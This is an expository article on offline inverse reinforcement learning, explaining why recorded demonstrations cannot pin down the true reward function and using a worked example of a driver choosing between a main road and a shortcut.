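# Learning reward functions from finite demonstrations without access to the environment: why the true reward cannot be inferred

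## What does it mean to learn a reward from recorded behaviour alone?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total reward. In IRL, an algorithm called the learner is given someone's behaviour and has to infer the reward function it was meant to maximise.

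People can often perform a task without being able to write down its scoring rule, and driving is the usual example. Jordan Alexander pointed out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that an engineer writing the rule by hand would have to list every behaviour that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recordings of people driving already contain those trade-offs in some form, and IRL aims to recover them.

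In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot act in the environment or obtain more data.

### States, actions and values

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in a state, $s$, and takes an action, $a$. The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function, $r(s,a)$, gives the agent's reward for the step, which is a number. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of rewards over one run of $H$ steps, $r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_H,a_H)$. If a task has no natural end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later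 rewards so that the sum stays finite.

For example, a driver at a junction can take either the main road or a shortcut to a destination. The main road has an immediate reward of −2, for the time and fuel, and always gets there. The shortcut has an immediate reward of −1, but it gets there with probability $q = 0.2$; the rest of the time an obstruction blocks it and the trip ends. Arriving brings a reward of 10, and getting stuck brings 0. So there are three states (junction, destination, stuck) and one decision, which the driver makes at the junction.

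To compare the two roads the driver needs their action values. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected return from the next state onward. At the junction the sum is short.

| Choice | Immediate reward | Chance of arriving | Expected reward at the end | Action value |
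|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | −2 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Shortcut | −1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

An optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ maximizes expected return, so $\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi)$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from the start. Here the optimal policy takes the main road every time. A driver who took the shortcut instead would earn 7 fewer points on average, and this difference is the regret of the shortcut policy.

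Much of the difficulty in IRL arises because an action's value depends on both the reward and the dynamics. The shortcut has a higher immediate reward than the main road, and our driver avoids it only because it rarely leads to the destination. An observer sees the avoidance but not the reason for it. Every demonstration (a recorded sequence of states and actions) shows the driver going from the junction to the main road to the destination, even if we record a thousand trips.

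### From behaviour back to reward

Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two of his motives have lasted. Russell wanted computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can specify the rewards by hand, and he argued that a reward function carries over to new conditions better than a policy does.

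Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the proposal into three algorithms. Two start from the demonstrator's complete policy, which specifies what the demonstrator would do in every state. The third starts from a finite set of observed trajectories, which Ng and Russell called the more realistic case. All three algorithms face degeneracy, Ng and Russell's term for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. To choose among these functions, they picked one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. They rightly presented this as a heuristic, since the recordings give no evidence that the demonstrator's own reward separates good from bad behaviour so sharply.

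Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to match the performance of the expert (the field's usual word for the demonstrator) rather than recover the expert's reward. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. Like many after them, they motivated the work with driving, where the trade-offs are hard to specify and the features might be speed, lane position and distance to the next car. Their algorithm stops after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. They acknowledged that it may never recover that reward, so the method can produce a competent driver without revealing what the expert valued.

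Arora and Doshi recount that IRL gained wide attention when researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Other researchers used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes. Since 2021, much of the theoretical work has focused on finding the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, rather than picking one reward.

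### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

There is an easier way to use demonstrations, and it needs no reward at all. Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as a list of questions and answers (in this state, the expert did that) and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace it to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, an autonomous driving system of 1988, and give its objective as

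$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Behavioural cloning chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ most probable. At the junction, a single recorded trip is enough to produce a policy that correctly takes the main road, without any knowledge of either road.

A cloned policy can fail when conditions change. Suppose the city clears the obstruction and the shortcut now gets through 95 times in 100. Its action value rises to −1 + 9.5 = 8.5, which is higher than the main road's 8. (The two roads break even at $q = 0.9$.) An agent that has the true reward and the new probabilities recalculates the values and switches to the shortcut. The cloned policy stays on the main road indefinitely, because it copied the choice of road without the reward that explained it. Arora and Doshi note that even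 a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function stays valid. Ng and Russell made a stronger claim, quoted in The Gradient, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task."

The other reason to learn a reward is to explain the expert's behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, describe IRL as a way to infer the expert's intent, whereas cloning only reproduces the behaviour. Someone who knows what a driver wants can predict the driver's choices on roads that aren't in the recordings.

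The true reward, which the demonstrator's behaviour is assumed to serve, has both advantages, but an inferred reward has them only if the inference went well. For example, a reward of 1 for choosing the main road and 0 for everything else accounts for every recorded trip. But an agent that maximises this reward will stay on the main road even after the city clears the shortcut, exactly as the cloned policy does, so learning the reward has no benefit over copying the behaviour.

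Arora and Doshi settle on scoring an inferred reward by how much return, under the true reward, the learned policy loses relative to the expert's. For an optimal expert, this difference in value is the learned policy's regret. They note that comparing the inferred reward's numbers directly with the true ones does not work, because rescaling a reward function leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Counting the states in which the learned policy departs from the expert's can also mislead, since one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the whole task. However, computing the difference in value requires the true reward, so researchers can use it only in test problems where they chose that reward themselves.

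### Four levels of access to the environment

To infer a reward from a choice, the learner needs some idea of what the alternatives would have led to. Studies called IRL vary a great deal in how the learner can find this out.

The assumption most favourable to the learner is that it knows the dynamics. Arora and Doshi describe this as the classical form of the problem, in which the learner infers a reward from a finite set of trajectories and full knowledge of the transition probabilities. At the junction, this means the learner knows that $q = 0.2$.

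With a simulator, or generative model, the learner does not know the probabilities but can choose any state and action and sample a next state. A thousand queries about the shortcut would return about 200 arrivals, enough for a good estimate of $q$ without any real driving. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues made this assumption in 2021, in the first analysis of how many samples IRL needs.

Online interaction is more demanding, because the learner has to start where the task starts and can find out about a place only by going there. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an agent in the middle of four paths, each leading to a different object. An expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may like carrots, or may much prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. The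 agent can't tell which from the recommendation, so it has to walk the paths to find out. In the paper's set-up, it can also keep asking the expert for advice as it explores. The learner in the junction example would have to drive into the shortcut itself and would get stuck, on average, eight times in ten.

With a fixed dataset even that is impossible. Sun and van der Schaar define offline IRL as the setting in which the dynamics are unknown and no further interaction can take place. Both conditions matter, because a learner that has a fixed set of demonstrations but fully knows the dynamics is in the classical setting, which is comparatively easy. An offline learner must get everything it knows about the environment from the recordings. Some datasets also include behaviour data, which are recordings of a policy other than the expert's and may show where other actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues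 analyse the case with two datasets, one from the expert and one from a second policy that at least sometimes takes the expert's actions.

Language models are an unusual case. When a model writes text, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Sun and van der Schaar therefore class the dynamics as known, so only the reward is missing.

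### Why the fixed dataset is the common case

Most of the theory was developed under more generous assumptions about the learner's access, which most applications do not satisfy. Lazzati and colleagues write that a learner that directs its own exploration and queries the expert at will is far from realistic, and that the usual applications of IRL are inherently offline.

Often somebody collected the recordings earlier for their own purposes. Arora and Doshi mention NGSIM, a dataset of real vehicle trajectories, from which a learner might infer how drivers weigh speed against safety when they merge onto a freeway. Nobody can ask those drivers to try a riskier merge. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) lists medical decision-making among the established applications of inverse reinforcement learning. A hospital's records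 show what doctors prescribed, but no ethics board would let an algorithm give patients a different treatment to learn more about the doctors' priorities.

Even when interaction with the environment is possible, it can be too dangerous or too expensive. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) give the examples of damaging a helicopter and injuring other people on the road. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which proposes an offline algorithm, cites cost, risk and infeasibility.

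Some early work addressed this case. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) considered problems with neither a formula for the dynamics nor a simulator to sample from. Its algorithms work with value functions directly instead of estimating the dynamics. They performed well against six other methods, including some that had the dynamics. These experiments were encouraging, but the paper gave no general account of what can and cannot be learned about a reward from offline data. At the end of 2023, Zhao and colleagues published what they believed was the first algorithm for the standard offline setting with a proven bound on the data it needs.

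The learner at the junction has only recordings of identical trips down the main road, and four separate obstacles keep it from inferring the driver's true reward. First, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including the one that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. Second, the recordings contain no trip down the shortcut, so they hold no direct evidence of where it leads or how often it gets there. Third, the recordings are finite, so even the learner's estimates of what the driver does and what follows from it contain errors. Fourth, inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected. Most often, the assumption is that the demonstrator behaves optimally, but Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that real data often come from several demonstrators,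 all of them imperfect to different degrees.

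## Would unlimited demonstrations reveal the true reward?

Suppose that, unlike an offline learner, the learner can watch as many trips as it likes, so it knows the driver's policy exactly. It also knows the dynamics, including the 0.2 chance that the shortcut gets through. Sampling error and unseen consequences then no longer matter, so any remaining doubt about the driver's reward must come from the relationship between reward and behaviour.

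Reward functions are only partially identifiable, so even unlimited demonstrations leave several of them indistinguishable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could work out the costs it was minimising. Economists met the same problem when modelling people's sequences of choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that rewards are not fully identifiable in those models.

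### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. It always includes the zero reward, because all policies are equally good under it. Finding one feasible reward is therefore trivial, and Zhao and colleagues give the learner the harder goal of recovering the whole set.

At the junction, a reward function consists of four numbers: one for each road, one for being at the destination and one for being stuck. The main road is optimal whenever

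$$r(\text{main}) + r(\text{destination}) \;\ge\; r(\text{shortcut}) + 0.2\, r(\text{destination}) + 0.8\, r(\text{stuck})$$

A million trips down the main road imply only this one inequality. If a reward function violates it, the same function with all its signs flipped satisfies it, so half of all conceivable rewards are consistent with this driver's choices.

For larger problems there is a formula that generates the set. It goes back to Ng and Russell, and Zhao and colleagues restate it. Pick any number $V(s)$ for each state, and any number $A(s,a) \ge 0$ for each action that the expert avoids. Then set

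$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{if the expert takes } a \text{ in } s\\[4pt] V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - A(s,a) & \text{if the expert avoids } a \text{ in } s \end{cases}$$

where the expectation runs over the next state $s'$, and $V$ is 0 once the run is over. This is the equation for action values, rearranged. An action that the expert takes has to be worth the full value of the state, $V(s)$. An avoided action is worth $A(s,a)$ less, and since $A$ is never negative, no avoided action can beat the expert's choice. So every choice of $V$ and $A$ produces a feasible reward. The converse also holds: Zhao and colleagues show that the formula reaches every feasible reward between −1 and 1, a range into which any finite reward function fits after rescaling.

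Here are four members of the set for the driver who always takes the main road.

| Reward function | $V$ at junction, destination, stuck | $A$ for the shortcut | Main road | Shortcut | At destination | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8, 10, 0 | 7 | −2 | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| Zero reward | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation reward | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reluctant driver | 0, −5, 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

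The imitation reward penalises the shortcut and is the same for everything else. It is the previous section's reward of 1 for choosing the main road, with 1 subtracted. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer who knows the single best action in each state can always build a similar reward by giving a positive value to that action and zero to the rest. The last row describes someone who enjoys the main road and dreads arriving. This person drives exactly like someone who is eager to arrive, so no number of recorded trips can show which of the two is driving.

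### Scaling and potential shaping

Some of this freedom is only a choice of units, since rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward at every step often leaves it unchanged too, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, limits this to cases where the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. Both roads at our junction take the same number of steps, so a bonus of 5 per step doesn't affect which road is optimal. If one road took more steps, the bonus would favour it.

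Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and changes the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 at the junction, and the potential is 0 once the run has ended. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding the potential terms leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the dynamics.

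We can reshape the true reward by giving the destination a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The main road now gives −2 + 10 = 8 immediately, and being at the destination gives 10 − 10 = 0. The shortcut gives 9 if the driver gets through and −1 if not, an average of 1. The two roads are still worth 8 and 1, but all the reward now comes at the junction. So we can't tell from the driver's behaviour whether the satisfaction comes from arriving or from setting out on a road that leads there.

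The shaped reward depends on both the action and where it leads. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers rewards with this dependence in general and describes another change that demonstrations can't reveal, called S′-redistribution. It moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. If a shortcut succeeds with probability $q = 0.2$, a reward of 9 on success and −1 on failure has the same average as a reward of 1 either way.

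### Does an imperfect expert reveal more?

An optimal expert shows which action is best but not by how much. Whether the shortcut is worse by 7 points or by a thousandth of a point, the driver would avoid it every time. A driver who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative, provided that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward.

The usual model of such a person is the Boltzmann-rational expert, whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value:

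$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

$\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. With $\beta = 0.5$ and action values of 8 for the main road and 1 for the shortcut, the driver is $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, times as likely to take the main road, and takes the shortcut on roughly 29 trips in 1,000. A learner that knows $\beta$ can use this frequency to calculate the gap of 7 between the action values. The imitation reward, with its gap of 1, predicts about 378 shortcuts in 1,000 trips, so it no longer fits the recordings.

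This only works if the learner has the right $\beta$. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same frequencies, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes. How often the expert makes a mistake must also depend on how much reward the mistake loses. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts such experts with "epsilon-greedy" ones, who act at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise take the best action. A driver who chooses between two routes by coin toss on 6 trips in 100 takes the shortcut about 30 times in 1,000, whether the gap in reward is 7 or 700.

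Even under the right model, the frequencies fix only part of the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces this to the fact that the policy depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state. A change that raises all of them equally is invisible. Cao and colleagues turned this into an exact description. For any function $v$ of the state that the learner cares to choose, exactly one reward function has that $v$ as its value function and reproduces the expert's policy:

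$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Comparing this with the formula for an optimal expert shows what the mistakes have bought. The arbitrary penalty $A$ has given way to a term that the learner can calculate from the recorded frequencies, but the value function is as free as before. (Cao and colleagues prove this for a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational expert, one who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. At a junction with a single decision the two coincide, and Skalse and colleagues show that they leave the same ambiguity in general.)

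Cao and colleagues also show this by counting unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward function has $nk$ unknowns. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, which leaves $n$ unknowns undetermined, one for each state. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, even perfect knowledge of the policy gives only 300 constraints on 400 unknowns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, showing that the reward is still identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to events that have probability zero.

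The simplest choice is $v = 0$ everywhere. At the junction, this gives the main road a reward of about −0.06 and the shortcut about −7.06, and all later rewards are zero. This is the imitation reward, now with a penalty of the right size, and it exactly predicts the driver's 29 shortcuts in 1,000.

Existing methods make similar choices. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods based on maximum entropy, a popular family of IRL algorithms, in effect assume a constant value function, and so treat the demonstrator as ignoring the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the resulting error for one estimator. The estimate equals the true reward plus a shaping term with $V$ as the potential, which is the discounted expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. For our driver, such a method would infer that the driver dislikes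 the shortcut for its own sake.

### Ordering data by the ambiguity it leaves

Skalse and colleagues put these results into a common framework. They treat each source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data that the source would produce in unlimited supply. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can tell the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ apart. A source $f$ is no more ambiguous than a source $g$ if every pair of rewards that $f$ confuses is also a pair that $g$ confuses:

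$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy shows which actions are optimal, so the learner can infer from it anything it could infer from an optimal policy. The reverse is not true, because an optimal policy doesn't show how much better those actions are than the others. Four of the sources are ordered below, and each leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the one above it.

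| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for moves that cannot happen |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The complete policy of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Recorded trips of an optimal expert | The above, plus most changes in states that the expert never visits |

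The order is only partial because, in some pairs of sources, each determines something about the reward that the other does not. The first row also depends heavily on an idealised kind of noise, in which the person comparing two stretches makes fewer errors the further apart they are in value. Recorded trips come last because they do not show what the expert would do in places it never goes. The rewards there can take almost any values that do not make going there worthwhile.

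The two rows for optimal experts rest on an assumption that would exclude the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action the expert never takes must then be strictly worse, so $A$ must be greater than 0. They concede that this assumption may be demanding, but it does little harm if it is wrong. If a driver always takes one of two equally good roads out of habit, the learner will rate the other road as worse, but a car that avoids that road loses nothing.

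### If every candidate leads to the same behaviour

This ambiguity does not always matter. Someone who wants a car to reach its destination does not need to know whether the reward comes on departure or on arrival. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating a use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy, as another function of the reward. A source's ambiguity does not affect that use if any two rewards that produce the same data from the source also give the same result. In a fixed environment, most of the sources they study meet this condition for computing an optimal policy.

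Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational expert, the learner arrives at a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. They call the remaining ambiguity "unproblematic". The result requires a correct model of the expert and applies only to the dynamics and discount factor under which the expert acted. Within those limits it seems right, and it is reassuring for a system that will stay in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded.

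The guarantee is weaker for an optimal expert, because the candidate rewards have the same best policy but usually differ in how they order the rest. Suppose a third road, a detour, also leads to the destination and is worth 5 under the true reward. The driver still always takes the main road, so a candidate reward that values the main road at 8, the shortcut at 5 and the detour at 0 fits every recording. An agent that finds the best policy under this candidate also takes the main road, but training often doesn't find the best policy. If the agent learns the second-best policy instead, it takes the shortcut and earns a true reward of 1, while the detour would have earned 5.

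### After the city clears the shortcut

The reply fails when the environment changes, and coping with change was a main reason for learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour. Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's well-known 1976 argument in economics that people adjust their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may mispredict the effects of a new policy. Predicting behaviour under new conditions requires knowing the rewards people actually face, not just a reward that reproduces what they did before.

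At the junction, suppose the city clears the obstruction completely, so that $q$ rises from 0.2 to 1.

| Reward function | Main road, $q = 0.2$ | Shortcut, $q = 0.2$ | Main road, $q = 1$ | Shortcut, $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Imitation reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Before the change, the main road is better under both rewards. Afterwards the shortcut is better under the true reward, by 9 points to 8, but an agent trained on the imitation reward stays on the main road and loses 1 point on every trip. Raising the penalty from 1 to 7, to match the noisy driver's frequencies, doesn't change this. More recordings from before the change wouldn't help either, since both rewards already fit all of them.

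The formula for the feasible set explains the failure. It contains $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, the expected value of the next state under the old dynamics. The imitation reward for the shortcut therefore reflects the risk of getting stuck, and it doesn't change when that risk disappears.

A potential-shaped reward still leads the agent to choose correctly after the change if the reward depends on outcomes, so shaping is not the cause of the error. The shaped reward from earlier is 9 when the agent gets through on the shortcut, so once the road is clear, the shortcut is worth 9 and the agent takes it. If the learner stores only one number per action, it records the old average of 1 for the shortcut, and the agent stays on the main road.

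Letting the reward depend on outcomes doesn't rescue the learner, because of redistribution. At $q = 0.2$ all of the following average 1, so even a Boltzmann-rational driver would behave identically under each of them:

| Shortcut gets through | Shortcut blocked | Average at $q = 0.2$ | Average at $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | −23.75 | 1 | 100 |

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If an action's dynamics change, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average under the new dynamics. They point out that a result this strong depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If an action has the same reward whatever the next state, that reward can't be redistributed across next states. But the imitation reward shows that the choice of $V$ can still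 produce a reward that fits the old behaviour and is wrong under the new dynamics.

Skalse and Abate show that even a small change in the dynamics can cause a large error, and illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to step right, it moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Two different rewards look identical on this floor because both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. (For example, a reward of −1 for a straight step right and 2 for each diagonal one averages 1.) Once the floor is dry and every step goes straight, one reward favours going right and the other favours going left.

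Changing the discount factor can have the same effect, even if the dynamics stay the same. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go to its goal directly or through an intermediate stop. Suppose the expert discounts at 0.9 per step, and we add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for the next leg. The two changes cancel for the expert, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. An agent that discounts at 0.8 gains 90 and loses only 80, so the route through the stop looks 10 points better than it should. Larger changes in the same ratio produce larger errors, and the expert's behaviour puts no limit on their size.

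These worst-case results show that the set contains rewards that go badly wrong. Whether an algorithm picks one depends on how it chooses among the candidates. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner which prefers simple or sparse rewards could do well if the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse too. At the junction, this preference would favor the imitation reward over the true one, because the imitation reward has one nonzero number and the true reward has three. Evidence from a second environment would be more useful. Here one recording might be enough, because the imitation reward would no longer fit if an optimal driver took the shortcut after the city cleared it.

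## What can the learner not know if it cannot try actions itself?

Suppose the learner still has unlimited demonstrations, so it knows exactly what the driver does at the junction, but now it has to work out the dynamics from the recordings. It can learn all it needs about the main road, which leads to the destination on every trip, and nothing about the shortcut, because this driver never takes it. The true chance $q$ that the shortcut gets through is 0.2, but any other value between 0 and 1 would produce the same recordings.

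If the learner knows $q$, it can tell which rewards fit the driver's behaviour, but not which of them is true. Without $q$, it often can't tell whether a reward fits.

### Dynamics that the recordings leave open

In the two-dataset setting of Lazzati and colleagues, the second dataset comes from a behaviour policy, which may also take actions that the expert avoids. If the behaviour policy is the same as the expert's, the learner has only demonstrations.

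Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy tries with positive probability. With enough data, the learner can estimate $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ as precisely as it likes for every pair in $\mathcal{Z}$. A pair outside $\mathcal{Z}$ never turns up, however long the recording goes on. So the learner can narrow the dynamics down to the following class, and no further:

$$[P] = \{\,P' : P'(\cdot \mid s,a) = P(\cdot \mid s,a) \ \text{ for all } (s,a) \in \mathcal{Z}\,\}$$

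Every member of the class produces the same recordings with the same probabilities. (In the paper, dynamics and rewards can also change from step to step, so coverage applies to combinations of state, action and step. This makes no difference here because our driver makes only one decision.) We assume the learner knows that the shortcut leaves the driver either at the destination or stuck. The class then contains one set of dynamics for each value of $q$ from 0 to 1.

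### Optimal only where the expert goes

The learner also cannot know what the expert would do in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. For example, a driver whose car is stuck could wait for a tow truck or walk. If the expert has never been stuck, no recording shows which they would choose.

Earlier theory required a feasible reward to make the expert's policy optimal in every state, including those the expert never reaches. To apply that definition, the learner would have to know what the driver does when stuck. Lazzati and colleagues ask only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible expected return from the start:

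$$J(\pi^E; r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi; r)$$

This is provably equivalent to requiring the expert's actions to be optimal in the states the expert reaches. Under such a reward, the agent can't get a higher return by leaving the expert's path, however well it acts afterwards, so it no longer matters whether our driver would wait or walk.

This change is sensible for training an agent that starts where the expert started, because some optimal policy then follows the expert throughout and never enters the unrecorded states. The argument is weaker for an agent that makes mistakes, since it may reach states where nothing makes the reward match what the expert would have wanted.

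Under the older definition, an offline learner can also be sure of almost nothing. Lazzati and colleagues show that if the behaviour policy misses at least one state at each step, any reward certain to meet that definition is "almost-constant". From the second step on, such a reward assigns the same value to all the expert's actions and all actions in unvisited states, and no higher value to the remaining actions.

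In an unvisited state the expert might take any action, so a reward is certain to fit only if it makes all of them equally good. Two actions that lead to the same place are equally good only if they give the same immediate reward. Since the actions might instead lead to different places, those places must have the same value too. At the junction, arriving would have to be as valuable as getting stuck, so the learner could never be certain of a reward that gives the driver a reason to go anywhere.

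Zhao and colleagues kept the older requirement in their offline analysis. Lazzati and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic unless the data cover the whole space. They point out that the imitation reward makes the expert optimal however little of the space the data cover.

### Two towns with the same recordings

Even under the more lenient definition, the learner can't recover the feasible set. For example, two towns could have the same junction. In the first, the shortcut gets the driver through with probability 0.2, and the driver has the true reward from our example. In the second, the probability is 0.95, but the driver dislikes the shortcut for its own sake. Both drivers always take the main road, so their recordings are identical.

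The first driver's true reward is feasible in the first town, where the main road is worth 8 and the shortcut 1, but not in the second, where the shortcut would be worth 8.5. A learner that has only the recordings must give the same answer in both towns, so it will be wrong about this reward in one of them.

Lazzati and colleagues build their general proof in the same way. They take two environments that are identical wherever the behaviour policy goes but differ in where one untried action leads. Their feasible sets differ, so the sets are some distance $c > 0$ apart. An algorithm can learn the feasible set if, with enough data, its estimate comes as close as we like to the right set, with a probability as high as we like.

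Suppose we ask for an error below $c/2$ with a probability above one half. No estimate can be that close to both sets. But the data have the same distribution in both environments, and so does the algorithm's output. In either environment, the output would therefore have to land near the first set more than half the time and near the second set more than half the time, which is impossible. (The distances in the paper obey a looser version of the triangle inequality, so the error has to be a smaller fraction of $c$, but the argument is the same.)

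The proof assumes the learner knows the expert's complete policy, so the failure comes entirely from not knowing the dynamics. Missing data about states that no policy can reach does no harm, because the rewards there never affect any policy's return. This exception does not cover the shortcut, because any driver can turn into it.

### Certified, possible and ruled out

Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two sets that the learner can recover. Write $\mathcal{R}(P')$ for the set of rewards that fit the expert if the dynamics are $P'$. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit under every dynamics the data allow, and the super-feasible set contains those that fit under at least one:

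$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{P' \in [P]} \mathcal{R}(P'), \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{P' \in [P]} \mathcal{R}(P')$$

The real dynamics $P$ belong to the class, so the real feasible set always lies between these two sets: $\mathcal{R}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal{R}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{R}^{\cup}$. If the behaviour policy tries every action in every state, the class contains only $P$ and all three sets are equal.

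A reward in the sub-feasible set is certain to fit the demonstrations, whatever the untried actions do. A reward outside the super-feasible set is ruled out. The learner cannot tell from the data whether any other reward fits.

At the junction, a reward fits if

$$r(\text{main}) + r(\text{destination}) \;\ge\; r(\text{shortcut}) + q\, r(\text{destination}) + (1-q)\, r(\text{stuck})$$

For the true reward this is $-2 + 10 \ge -1 + 10q$, so the true reward fits only if $q$ is at most 0.9. The table shows the same test for some other rewards.

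| Reward function | Main road | Shortcut | At destination | Stuck | Fits if | No data on the shortcut | $q = 0.2$ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −2 | −1 | 10 | 0 | $q \le 0.9$ | Possible | Certified |
| Opposite of the true reward | 2 | 1 | −10 | 0 | $q \ge 0.9$ | Possible | Ruled out |
| Imitation reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Always | Certified | Certified |
| Reluctant driver | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | Always | Certified | Certified |
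| Equal roads | −1 | −1 | 10 | 0 | Always | Certified | Certified |
| Shortcut lover | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never | Ruled out | Ruled out |

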